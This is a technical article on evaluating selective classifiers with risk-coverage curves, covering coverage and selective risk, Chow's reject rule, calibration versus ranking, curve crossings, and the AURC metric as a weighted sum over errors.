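# Risk-coverage evaluation of selective classification: comparing uncertainty methods across operating points

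## Selective classifiers, risk and coverage

A selective classifier can abstain, whereas an ordinary classifier labels every input. It adds a rule that accepts or rejects each prediction. Rejected cases go to a person or a slower system, or are left unlabeled. This suits tasks such as medical screening, where most cases are easy and a wrong answer does more harm than a late one.

A selective classifier's coverage is the share of all inputs whose predictions it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. A stricter acceptance rule lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the rule tightens, and researchers use it to compare uncertainty methods, which estimate how far to trust each prediction. Two curves can cross, which complicates the comparison. For example, one system may have a lower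 error rate than another when both accept half of their predictions, but a higher one when both accept nearly all of them.

### Origins

Selective classification comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered readers for numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and device noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow added a rejection channel to the channels for individual characters. One criterion in the paper was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's second paper, from 1970, sought the lowest rejection rate for a given error rate, which the system attains by rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Chow also noted that rejection seldom removes errors one for one, because it also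 removes some predictions that would have been right. Every later method shares this drawback. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers.

Chow counted errors as a share of all inputs, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, counted them as a share of the accepted inputs, which is now the usual practice. They also adopted the term "selective classification" for what earlier authors had called classification with a reject option, and named the risk-coverage trade-off. Their theorems concern noise-free problems, in which some perfect classifier exists, but their goal is general. They described a learning system that receives an error limit, such as 2%, and returns a classifier that meets it with the largest possible coverage.

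Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pursued that goal for networks that someone has already trained. Their method leaves the network as it is and uses labelled data to choose a threshold that keeps the risk below the user's limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while still answering for almost 60% of the test images. (A prediction counted as correct there if the true category was among the network's five best guesses.)

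### Three parts and two measures

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a combination of a classifier $f$ that labels each input $x$, a confidence score $\kappa$ for each prediction, and a threshold $\tau$. The system returns $f(x)$ if $\kappa(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Some papers use an uncertainty score instead, which reverses the ranking, so the system accepts predictions that score below the threshold.

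On a test set of $N$ inputs with known labels $y_i$, coverage is

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\kappa(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

and selective risk is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[\kappa(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\kappa(x_i) \ge \tau]}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first formula divides the number of accepted predictions by the number of inputs. The second divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions, so it is undefined when the system accepts nothing. Both are estimates of population quantities. Over the whole population of inputs, coverage is the probability that the system accepts, and selective risk is the expected loss given that it accepts. The loss is usually 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer,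 though the definition allows other losses.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, accepts 800 predictions and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5%. Chow's way of counting would give 40/1,000, or 4%. This is the generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, and it equals selective risk times coverage. If a stricter threshold leaves 400 accepted predictions with 20 errors, the generalized risk halves to 2%, but the selective risk stays at 5%, so an accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as before.

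### From a sorted list to a curve

The threshold affects only which predictions pass, so tracing the whole curve takes no new training and no new predictions. The evaluator sorts the test predictions from most to least confident and marks each one as right or wrong. Let $e_j$ be 1 if the prediction at rank $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accepting the top $k$ predictions then gives

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad R_k = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k}{k}.$$

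Running $k$ from 1 to $N$ gives every point on the curve. Each is an operating point, which consists of a threshold and the coverage and risk that result from it. At the right-hand end of the curve, where coverage is full, the risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a typical example of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its error rate is about 5% when it classifies every image and about 0.5% when it classifies only the 80% in which it has the most confidence.

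If the score carries no information, the system rejects predictions in random order, so the expected error rate is the same at every coverage and the curve is flat. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this flat curve as the baseline for a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The oracle curve is the best possible one, where the system accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one.

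Real risk-coverage curves are jagged. Accepting another correct prediction lowers the risk, or leaves it at zero. Adding a wrong one to $k$ accepted predictions with risk $R_k$ raises the risk by $(1 - R_k)/(k+1)$, which is large when $k$ is small. A mistake among the most confident predictions therefore produces a tall spike at the left of the curve, while the same mistake among the least confident barely changes the curve.

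The sorted list also assumes that the scores differ. Without ties, coverage moves in steps of $1/N$ (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026). With ties, a plain threshold has to accept or reject all predictions with the same score together. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) shows that this can severely limit the choice of threshold when a language model acts as the classifier and states its own confidence as a number. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the stated confidence offered between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which to accept. GPT-4o-mini had only two on one language-inference task. The curve then has few steps, and an operator who wants the most confident 70% of cases may find no threshold that selects them. Accepting the tied cases at random, with a fixed probability, makes the missing coverages achievable,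 but chance then decides which of those cases receive an answer.

Scores must also be comparable across the list. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested in five rounds and rescaled the confidence scores separately in each. Pooling all five rounds' predictions into one list mixes those scales, and according to the paper, the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average over the five curves.

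### Two ways to read the curve

A deployed system runs at one threshold, so its operator cares about one region of the risk-coverage curve. The operator can specify that region in two natural ways.

Risk at coverage is the selective risk when the classifier accepts a fixed share of inputs. Risk@80, for example, is the error rate on the 80% of inputs where the classifier is most confident. This measure suits a clinic whose staff can review only a fixed number of cases. If its laboratory receives 1,000 slides a day and its specialists can review 200, the system must answer for the other 800, and Risk@80 estimates the share of those answers that will be wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage for a system that reasons about scientific claims.

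Coverage at risk is the largest share of inputs that a system can answer while keeping its selective risk within a set limit. For Cov@5, that limit is 5%. The metric suits a service with an error limit in its contract or safety rules that can send as many cases to human review as necessary but aims to send few. Some authors report the same quantity as coverage under a selective accuracy constraint, so a 5% risk limit becomes a 95% accuracy constraint.

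In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) formulate selective classification as two optimization problems. The first minimizes selective risk subject to a minimum coverage, and the second maximizes coverage subject to a maximum selective risk. They knew of no earlier formal definition of the first problem. Chow's 1957 criterion is very close, though, because at a fixed rejection rate the selective risk is Chow's error rate divided by a constant, so minimizing either gives the same solution.

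An operator can fix coverage using only the scores of incoming cases, by counting how many exceed a threshold, but fixing risk also requires labels to show which predictions are right. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, studied systems that meet unfamiliar kinds of input after deployment. Because they had no such inputs beforehand, they could not set the threshold by risk and set it by coverage instead.

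Coverage at risk is usually defined as the largest coverage that satisfies the risk limit. The definition has to specify the largest because an empirical curve rises and falls, so it may cross the limit several times and satisfy it over several separate ranges of coverage. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) applies this rule by choosing, among all thresholds that reach the required accuracy, the one that keeps the most samples. It also allows a tolerance of one in a million so that rounding does not exclude a threshold that meets the target exactly. If no threshold qualifies, the system abstains on everything and its coverage is zero, as in the rules that *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) examines.

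### An example with ten predictions

Suppose two systems label the same ten inputs, and each ranks its own predictions from most to least confident. System A is wrong at ranks 3 and 9. System B is wrong at ranks 7, 8 and 10. Without abstention, A is more accurate, with 80% correct against B's 70%.

| Coverage | A at this rank | A: selective risk | B at this rank | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
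| 10% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 30% | wrong | 33.3% | right | 0% |
| 40% | right | 25% | right | 0% |
| 50% | right | 20% | right | 0% |
| 60% | right | 16.7% | right | 0% |
| 70% | right | 14.3% | wrong | 14.3% |
| 80% | right | 12.5% | wrong | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 22.2% | right | 22.2% |
| 100% | right | 20% | wrong | 30% |

At 50% coverage, A has one error among five accepted predictions, a risk of 20%, and B has none. At 80% coverage, A has one error in eight (12.5%) and B has two (25%). B is therefore the better choice for a clinic that can review half of its cases, and A is better for one that can review only a fifth.

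The ranking of A and B also reverses when we fix a risk limit and compare coverage. With a limit of 10% risk, A can answer 20% of the inputs and B can answer 60%. With a limit of 20%, A can answer all of them and B only 70%.

The 20% limit also shows why the convention of taking the largest qualifying coverage matters. A's curve exceeds the limit at 30% coverage, returns to it at 50%, exceeds it again at 90% and ends exactly on it at 100%. Starting from the strictest threshold and stopping at the first violation would give A a coverage of 20% instead of 100%. The result is also fragile because it rests on only ten predictions. If A's last prediction had been wrong, its coverage at 20% risk would have dropped from 100% to 80%.

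### Fewer errors or a better ranking

A is more accurate, but B orders its predictions better. Xia and Bouganis similarly distinguish between improving a selective classifier by making fewer errors and improving it by getting better at rejecting the errors that remain.

System A could improve in either way. If a better confidence score moved both errors to the bottom of the list without changing the predictions, A's risk at 50% coverage would fall from 20% to 0%, and its coverage at 10% risk would rise from 20% to 80%. Its error rate at full coverage would still be 20%, because the ranking has no effect when the system accepts every prediction. If instead a better classifier corrected either error and the ranking stayed the same, A would reach full coverage at 10% risk. Correcting the error at rank 3 would also reduce the risk at 50% coverage to 0%, while correcting the one at rank 9 would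 leave it at 20%. The benefit of an accuracy gain at a given operating point therefore depends on where the corrected errors were in the ranking.

Once the classifier is fixed, performance depends only on how well the score orders inputs by their likelihood of being correct, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) observes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares two scores on 10,000 test images, 708 of which were misclassified. One score is entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and the other combines three signals. The 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy by entropy included 8 errors, compared with 34 for the combined score. The counts were 98 and 171 among the top 8,000 images, and 281 and 286 among the top 9,000. Reporting only the risk at 90% coverage would therefore hide the difference at 50% coverage, where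 the combined score had about four times the error rate of entropy.

Correctness AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In the ten-prediction example, A has 8 correct and 2 wrong predictions, which form 16 pairs. The correct prediction ranks higher in 9 of them, so A's AUROC is 0.56. B has 21 pairs, 19 of them in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC reflects B's better ranking but not A's higher accuracy. It also averages over the whole list, so an operator cannot use it to choose between the systems at 80% coverage.

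The usual baseline score is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax, the last step of most neural classifiers, turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, one per class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest number and uses that number as its confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who call this score softmax response, pointed out that it need not be a true probability, because selection depends only on how it ranks the predictions. They compared it with a more compute-intensive score, which measures how much the output varies when the network runs repeatedly with random parts switched off. On two sets of small images, the risk-coverage curves were nearly identical. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, softmax response gave an error rate of 10% and the other score gave more than 20%.

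### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 70% of predictions with confidence 0.7 are correct. A doctor weighing a patient's risk of cancer needs calibration, but it guarantees neither accuracy nor a useful ranking. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that a model which always outputs the average frequency is calibrated. Such a model gives every patient the same score, so it cannot rank them.

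Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibration and ranking with two hypothetical models that forecast stock movements. The first is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every forecast, so it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence is useless for selection. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so it ranks its forecasts perfectly despite being badly calibrated. An investor who tolerates 1% risk gets no coverage from the first model and 40% from the second. At 5% risk, coverage rises to 100% for the first model and stays at 40% for the second.

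Recalibration does not necessarily improve a risk-coverage curve. An adjustment that preserves the order of the scores changes the threshold values but leaves the accepted set at each coverage the same. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such adjustments do little for selective classification. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, improved the ranking in most of the ImageNet classifiers they tested. These findings are compatible because temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence when there are more than two classes, though not when there are only two. It divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, and with more than two classes the largest probability depends on all of those outputs.

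### Ensembles and cascades

A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained independently from different random starting points. The system averages their softmax outputs, predicts the class with the highest average and typically derives its confidence from the same averages. Averaging can correct some errors and reorder the predictions, so an ensemble may improve a curve in both of the ways described above. A lower curve alone does not show which of them caused the improvement. Running an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one of them.

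To save computation, a cascade runs its models in sequence and stops when the result is good enough, so only some inputs reach the later stages. In the cascades that Xia and Bouganis study, the stages are the members of a deep ensemble, and each stage outputs the average prediction of the members run so far. The system makes two decisions about each input. The exit decision determines whether another model runs, and so how much computation the input uses. The acceptance decision comes afterwards and determines whether the system answers or abstains. An input that exits early keeps the first model's confidence score, while one that continues receives the ensemble's, so a cascade's risk-coverage curve is built by ranking inputs on scores from both.

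## Theory: what limits a risk-coverage curve and when two curves cross

### The oracle ceiling

A confidence score can separate a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones, but it cannot make more of them correct. This limits selective accuracy, which is one minus the selective risk. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy at full coverage, so that on $N$ inputs it makes $aN$ correct predictions. At coverage $c$ the system accepts $cN$ predictions, and the correct ones among them number at most $cN$ and at most $aN$. Dividing both limits by $cN$ gives the oracle ceiling:

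$$\text{selective accuracy at coverage } c \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this count as a feasibility test in *One Score, Two Decisions*. A target accuracy $t$ at coverage $c$ requires $a \ge tc$. For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of inputs can reach at most 88.9% accuracy when it answers 90% of them. An operator who needs 95% accuracy at that coverage must find a classifier with a full-coverage accuracy of at least 85.5%. To reach 95% accuracy with the original classifier, the operator would have to reduce coverage to at most $a/t$, or 84.2%.

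No uncertainty method changes these figures while the predictions stay the same. Jiang and colleagues, who apply the test to language models that diagnose rare diseases, name the remaining options: a more accurate predictor, a lower target, or a longer list of suggested answers. If the system returns a list, $a$ becomes the share of inputs whose list contains the right answer.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. To reach the ceiling at every coverage, a system must also rank every correct prediction above every incorrect one, as the oracle curve does. An evaluator who knows the labels can always sort a test set this way, but a deployed score depends only on the input, and some inputs are ambiguous. If one in ten scans with a certain appearance turns out to be malignant, no score based on appearance can tell which ones are malignant.

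Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's prediction for input $x$ is correct. The best possible score for that classifier ranks inputs by $\eta_h(x)$, and its selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is the average of $\eta_h$ over the fraction $c of inputs ranked highest. This accuracy matches the ceiling at every coverage only if $\eta_h$ is 0 or 1 for almost every input.

### Chow's rule

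Chow's rule gives the threshold for this ideal ranking when abstention has a known price. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstention costs $\rho$. If the system answers with the most likely class, its expected cost on input $x$ is the probability of an error,

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

The system should answer if $r(x) < \rho$ and abstain if $r(x) > \rho$. If the two are equal, both choices have the same expected loss. The rule also works when some errors are worse than others, if $r(x)$ is the lowest expected loss of any label.

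*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. With $\rho = 0.2$, the system predicts the positive class if its probability is above 0.8, predicts the negative class if that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The system makes the same prediction whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so its estimates only need to fall on the correct side of each threshold. With two classes, $r(x)$ never exceeds 0.5, so the system should always answer when $\rho > 0.5$.

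Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also showed that the optimal system's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates. If the threshold on $r(x)$ rises slightly from $\alpha$, the newly accepted inputs each have an error probability of about $\alpha$, so they add $\alpha$ times their share of all inputs to the generalized risk. Summing these additions from the strictest threshold upwards gives the generalized risk at any operating point without labels, but only if the probabilities are exact.

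By the same argument, every point on the ideal curve corresponds to a particular trade-off between abstentions and errors. At threshold $\alpha$, accepting slightly more inputs adds errors at a rate of $\alpha$ per extra answer, so an operator who stops there treats one abstention as being as bad as $\alpha$ errors. This rate is higher than the selective risk, which averages over the safer inputs too. A system with a selective risk of 5% may therefore be answering some inputs with an error probability far above 5%.

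### Three requirements and one form of solution

Many operators have no price for abstention. A hospital would struggle to express a missed tumour and an hour of a specialist's time in the same unit, and Franc and colleagues give this kind of mismatch as a reason to set a limit on risk or coverage instead. They compared their two formulations, the risk limit and the coverage requirement, with Chow's fixed price for abstention. If the true probabilities are known, all three have an optimal solution of the same form:

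1. Predict the label with the lowest expected loss.
2. Compute the expected loss $r(x)$ of that prediction.
3. Accept the prediction if $r(x) < \alpha$, reject it if $r(x) > \alpha$, and accept it with a fixed probability if $r(x) = \alpha$.

Only the threshold $\alpha$ and the probability for ties depend on the formulation. Franc and Prusa had already proved this in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* for the formulations with a penalty for abstaining and with a limit on risk.

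The result also applies to classifiers that are not optimal. With the classifier fixed, $r(x)$ becomes the expected loss of its prediction, and a threshold on $r(x)$ still gives the best choice of inputs to accept. Any score that puts the inputs in the same order as $r(x)$ works equally well, and Franc and colleagues call this a proper uncertainty score. An operator can therefore build one classifier and one score, decide later which requirement to impose, and meet it by moving the threshold.

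However, the three requirements are not interchangeable, because they lead to different thresholds when the inputs change. Suppose $r(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A threshold $\alpha$ then accepts a share $2\alpha$ of the inputs, with an average error probability of $\alpha/2$. An abstention penalty of 0.2, a risk limit of 10% and a coverage requirement of 40% all give $\alpha = 0.2$. Now suppose that the error probability drops to zero for half of the inputs and stays the same for the other half.

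| Requirement | Old threshold | New threshold | New coverage | New selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention costs 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% | 2.9% |
| Selective risk at most 10% | 0.2 | 0.43 | 93% | 10% |
| Coverage at least 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

The risk limit now lets the system answer inputs that it has a 43% chance of getting wrong, because the trivial inputs lower the overall error rate. The coverage requirement lets it stop at 40%, although it could answer half of all inputs without a mistake. Only the price produces the same decision for the same input before and after the change. An operator who cares about each case therefore has a reason to set a price, even a rough one, while an operator who is responsible for an overall error rate may prefer the risk limit.

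When each rejection carries a fixed penalty, the threshold equals that penalty only if the system's error probabilities are right, so calibration matters. A limit on risk or coverage requires only that the scores rank predictions correctly and that the threshold is suitable. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that the maximum softmax probability is the optimal score if the softmax outputs are the true class probabilities. This helps explain why it is the usual baseline, but trained networks rarely satisfy the condition. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images.

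### Dominance

One risk-coverage curve dominates another if its selective risk is never higher at the same coverage and is lower at some coverage. The system with the dominant curve is then at least as good under all three requirements. At a fixed coverage, this follows from the definition. Under a risk limit, the dominant system meets the limit at every coverage where the other does. With a penalty for each abstention, both systems incur the same total penalty for abstaining at equal coverage, and the dominant one makes no more errors.

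A narrower comparison is possible between two single operating points, even at different coverages. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identified three cases in which one rejection rule beats another at any price between 0 and the cost of an error:

- Both reject the same number of inputs, and the better one accepts more correct predictions.
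- Both accept the same number of correct predictions, and the better one rejects more inputs.
- Both accept the same number of errors, and the better one rejects fewer inputs.

A single condition covers all three. One operating point is at least as good as another at every $\rho$ from 0 to 1 exactly when it has no more accepted errors and no fewer accepted correct predictions. We compare points by their average loss per input, which is the generalized risk plus $\rho(1-c)$. This is linear in $\rho$, so it is enough to check $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0$, only accepted errors add to the loss. At $\rho = 1$, an abstention adds as much as an error, so only accepted correct predictions reduce the loss. If one point has more of both, the better choice depends on $\rho$.

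Franc and colleagues' result implies that the same classifier and the same ranking of inputs are best at every coverage. A system that has both attains the lowest possible risk at every coverage, so its curve is never above any other. If the curves of two real systems cross, each system falls short of this ideal over some range of coverage.

### How two curves cross

For two curves to cross, one system (A) must make fewer errors overall and the other (B) must make fewer errors among its most confident predictions. Let $E_A(k)$ and $E_B(k)$ be the numbers of errors among each system's $k$ most confident predictions. At equal coverage, both systems accept the same number of predictions, so the one with fewer accepted errors has the lower selective risk. The sign of $D(k) = E_A(k) - E_B(k)$ therefore determines which curve is lower.

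At full coverage $D$ is negative, because A makes fewer errors overall. At some stricter threshold $D$ is positive, because A makes more high-confidence errors. Accepting one more prediction changes $D$ by at most 1, so $D$ must equal zero somewhere in between. The curves meet there, as they first do at 70% coverage in the earlier example with ten predictions. They may meet several times, because $D$ can change sign again.

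The same count gives the range of coverage over which higher accuracy guarantees lower risk. Suppose A's accuracy is higher than B's by $d$, so that B makes $dN$ more errors. If both systems reject $m$ predictions, B removes at most $m$ errors, and A may remove none. A still has fewer accepted errors as long as $m < dN$, so its risk is guaranteed to be lower at any coverage above $1-d$. Below that, accuracy alone does not determine the order, since B might reject only errors and A only correct predictions. For example, a lead of two percentage points guarantees lower risk only above 98% coverage.

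Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, found that a classifier that is more accurate than another at full coverage can be less accurate once both reject some examples. They trained several standard classifiers on 50 artificial examples built to resemble gene-expression data, tested them on 10,000 more, and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. With no rejection, a support vector machine with a radial kernel was about 87% accurate and a random forest 85%. At 50% rejection, the random forest was more accurate.

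Classifiers with similar accuracy at full coverage can also differ once they reject examples. In the same experiment, linear discriminant analysis and a linear support vector machine had almost the same accuracy without rejection. The support vector machine was ahead at rejection rates between about 3% and 45%, and linear discriminant analysis was ahead at higher rates. Nadeem and colleagues also describe pairs of curves that start together and then diverge, and pairs that stay about the same distance apart. A comparison at full coverage identifies the better classifier at every other operating point only for the evenly spaced pairs.

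An operator cannot tell from unlabelled scores alone which confidence score is better at a given coverage. Jiang and colleagues prove this with a system that ranks possible answers and has two candidate confidence scores, the score of its top answer and the margin between the top two. In their construction, the two are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one scenario the top answer is correct exactly when the margin exceeds 0.5, and in the other exactly when the top score does. Overall accuracy is 50% in both. At 50% coverage, selecting by margin gives 100% accuracy in the first scenario and 50% in the second, while selecting by top score gives the reverse. The unlabelled scores have the same distribution in both scenarios, so no statistic computed from them can identify the better choice.

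### Rescaling the score

A short argument shows why an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores cannot move the curve. Let $\psi$ be a strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, and replace each score $\kappa(x)$ by $\psi(\kappa(x))$. Then

$$\kappa(x) \ge \tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \psi(\kappa(x)) \ge \psi(\tau),$$

so the new threshold $\psi(\tau)$ accepts the same predictions as the old threshold $\tau$.

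A calibration function has to be strictly increasing to preserve the risk-coverage curve. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can both map a range of different scores to one value, which creates ties and removes the operating points inside that range. Rabanser and Papernot use both methods as examples of calibration that preserves the order and therefore the curve, though they later make this same objection to histogram binning.

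Temperature scaling is different because it acts on the logits, the network's raw outputs before the softmax. Let $g_j$ be the difference between the largest logit and the logit of another class $j$. At temperature $T$, the maximum softmax probability is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-g_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. With two classes the sum has only one term, so the order stays the same. With more classes, the temperature changes how much each rival contributes. At a very low temperature the closest rival determines the order. At a very high one the order depends on the sum of all the differences, so distant rivals matter too.

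Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which changing the temperature reverses the confidence ranking of two inputs. The first input has logits −2, −3 and −3, so both other classes are 1 below the top. The second has logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so one class is 0.1 below the top and the other is 3 below. At $T = 1$ the first input has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At $T = 3$ the second does, 0.428 against 0.411, so the system would accept it first.

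They argue that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This does not follow, because a pair swaps order if its scores cross once between $T = 1$ and the chosen temperature, and that can happen to many pairs.

Cattelan and Silva found that adjusting the temperature can improve a classifier's confidence ranking a lot or not at all. They scored rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier with unusually poor confidence scores, choosing the temperature to improve the ranking lowered the score from 0.440 to 0.196. Choosing it to fit the label probabilities, as ordinary calibration does, lowered the score only to 0.351. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the best temperature left the score unchanged at 0.184. They suggest that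 some networks give too much probability to very unlikely classes, and that a low temperature helps by concentrating on the largest logits.

### Splitting the gap below the ceiling

Rabanser and Papernot tried to attribute the distance between a real system and the oracle ceiling to separate causes. Their selective classification gap at coverage $c$ is

$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{selective accuracy at } c,$$

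and its area over all coverages is the E-AURC, a common summary of ranking quality. For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label is 1. Let $A_c$ be the set of inputs that the system accepts, and $A_c^\star$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta_h$. Write $Q(S)$ for the average of $\eta_h$ over a set of inputs $S$, which is the classifier's accuracy on that set. Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these terms:

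| Term | Definition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | $\mathbb{E}[1-\max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A_c]$ | Errors that even the best classifier would make |
| Capacity | $\mathbb{E}[\lvert\eta_h-\eta\rvert \mid A_c]$ | Shortfall of this classifier from the best one |
| Ranking | $Q(A_c^\star) - Q(A_c)$ | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs |
| Sampling | $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | Chance variation with $n$ test inputs, at confidence $1-\delta$ |

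The first three terms are meant to bound the gap in the whole population, and the fourth applies when the gap is measured on a test set. A further term allows for imperfect training and distribution shift.

With these definitions, the population bound is false. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.1 for every input and the classifier always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 0.1 at every coverage, but the ceiling at 10% coverage is $\min(1, 0.1/0.1) = 1$, so the gap is 0.9. The label noise is 0.1. The capacity term is 0 because $\eta_h$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, and the ranking term is 0 because the classifier is equally likely to be correct on every input. The terms add up to 0.1, so they do not bound the gap of 0.9.

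The main problem is the capacity term, which measures the gap between the probability that the prediction is correct and the probability that the label is 1. The gap is zero whenever the classifier predicts 1, however bad that prediction is. When the classifier predicts 0, the gap can be large even if the prediction is excellent. For example, if $\eta(x) = 0.02$, predicting 0 is the best choice and is right 98% of the time, yet the term is 0.96.

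The longer proof in the paper's Appendix B.1 repeats this definition. It also starts from the claim that at least a fraction $a$ of the population has $\eta_h(x) = 1$, reasoning that $a$ is the average of $\eta_h$. In the example, $a$ is 0.1, but no inputs have $\eta_h(x) = 1$.

A natural repair is to define the capacity term as the actual shortfall from the best possible classifier, $\mathbb{E}[\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - \eta_h \mid A_c]$. In the example the best classifier always predicts 0 and is right 90% of the time, so the shortfall is 0.8. Together with the label noise this gives 0.9, exactly the gap. But with this definition the first two terms always add up to

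$$\mathbb{E}[1 - \eta_h \mid A_c],$$

which is the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, because the ceiling is at most 1. The repaired bound is therefore true but trivial, and it would hold without the ranking term. It does not divide the gap among causes.

A more useful split is exact:

$$\Delta(c) = \left(\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - Q(A_c^\star)\right) + \left(Q(A_c^\star) - Q(A_c)\right).$$

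The first bracket is the part of the gap that no confidence score can remove for a fixed classifier. The second is the ranking term, which a better score can reduce to zero. In the example with a constant probability of 0.1, the whole gap is in the first bracket. Even an optimal system can have a large gap. For example, when $r(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the best possible system is 90% accurate at 40% coverage, where the ceiling is 100%. A large gap alone is therefore not evidence of a poor confidence score.

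The sampling term also needs a correction, because one constant $C$ does not work for every coverage. At coverage $c$, only about $cn$ of the $n$ test inputs contribute to the measured selective accuracy, so its chance variation is of order $1/\sqrt{cn}$. With 10,000 test inputs and 1% coverage, selective accuracy is estimated from only 100 predictions.

The paper's experiments do not depend on the faulty inequality. Rabanser and Papernot added increasing noise to an artificial problem with two interlocking classes, and accuracy fell across the range of coverage. More expressive models came closer to the ceiling on this problem and on two sets of photographs. These results support label noise and model capacity as causes of the gap, but they do not measure how much each contributes.

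## Metric studies: what the area under the curve rewards

When two risk-coverage curves cross, neither system is better at every operating point. A benchmark that compares dozens of methods still has to rank them, and most benchmarks do so by reducing each curve to one number. The usual number is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. Any such average implies a judgement about which operating points matter, which we can see by working out how much a single error adds to the total.

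### AURC as a sum over errors

AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. In the earlier notation, where $e_i = 1$ marks an error at rank $i$ of $n$,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_1 + \dots + e_k}{k}.$$

An error at rank $i$ enters the accepted set once $k$ reaches $i$, and from then on it adds $1/k$ to the selective risk. Collecting these contributions gives

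$$\text{AURC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

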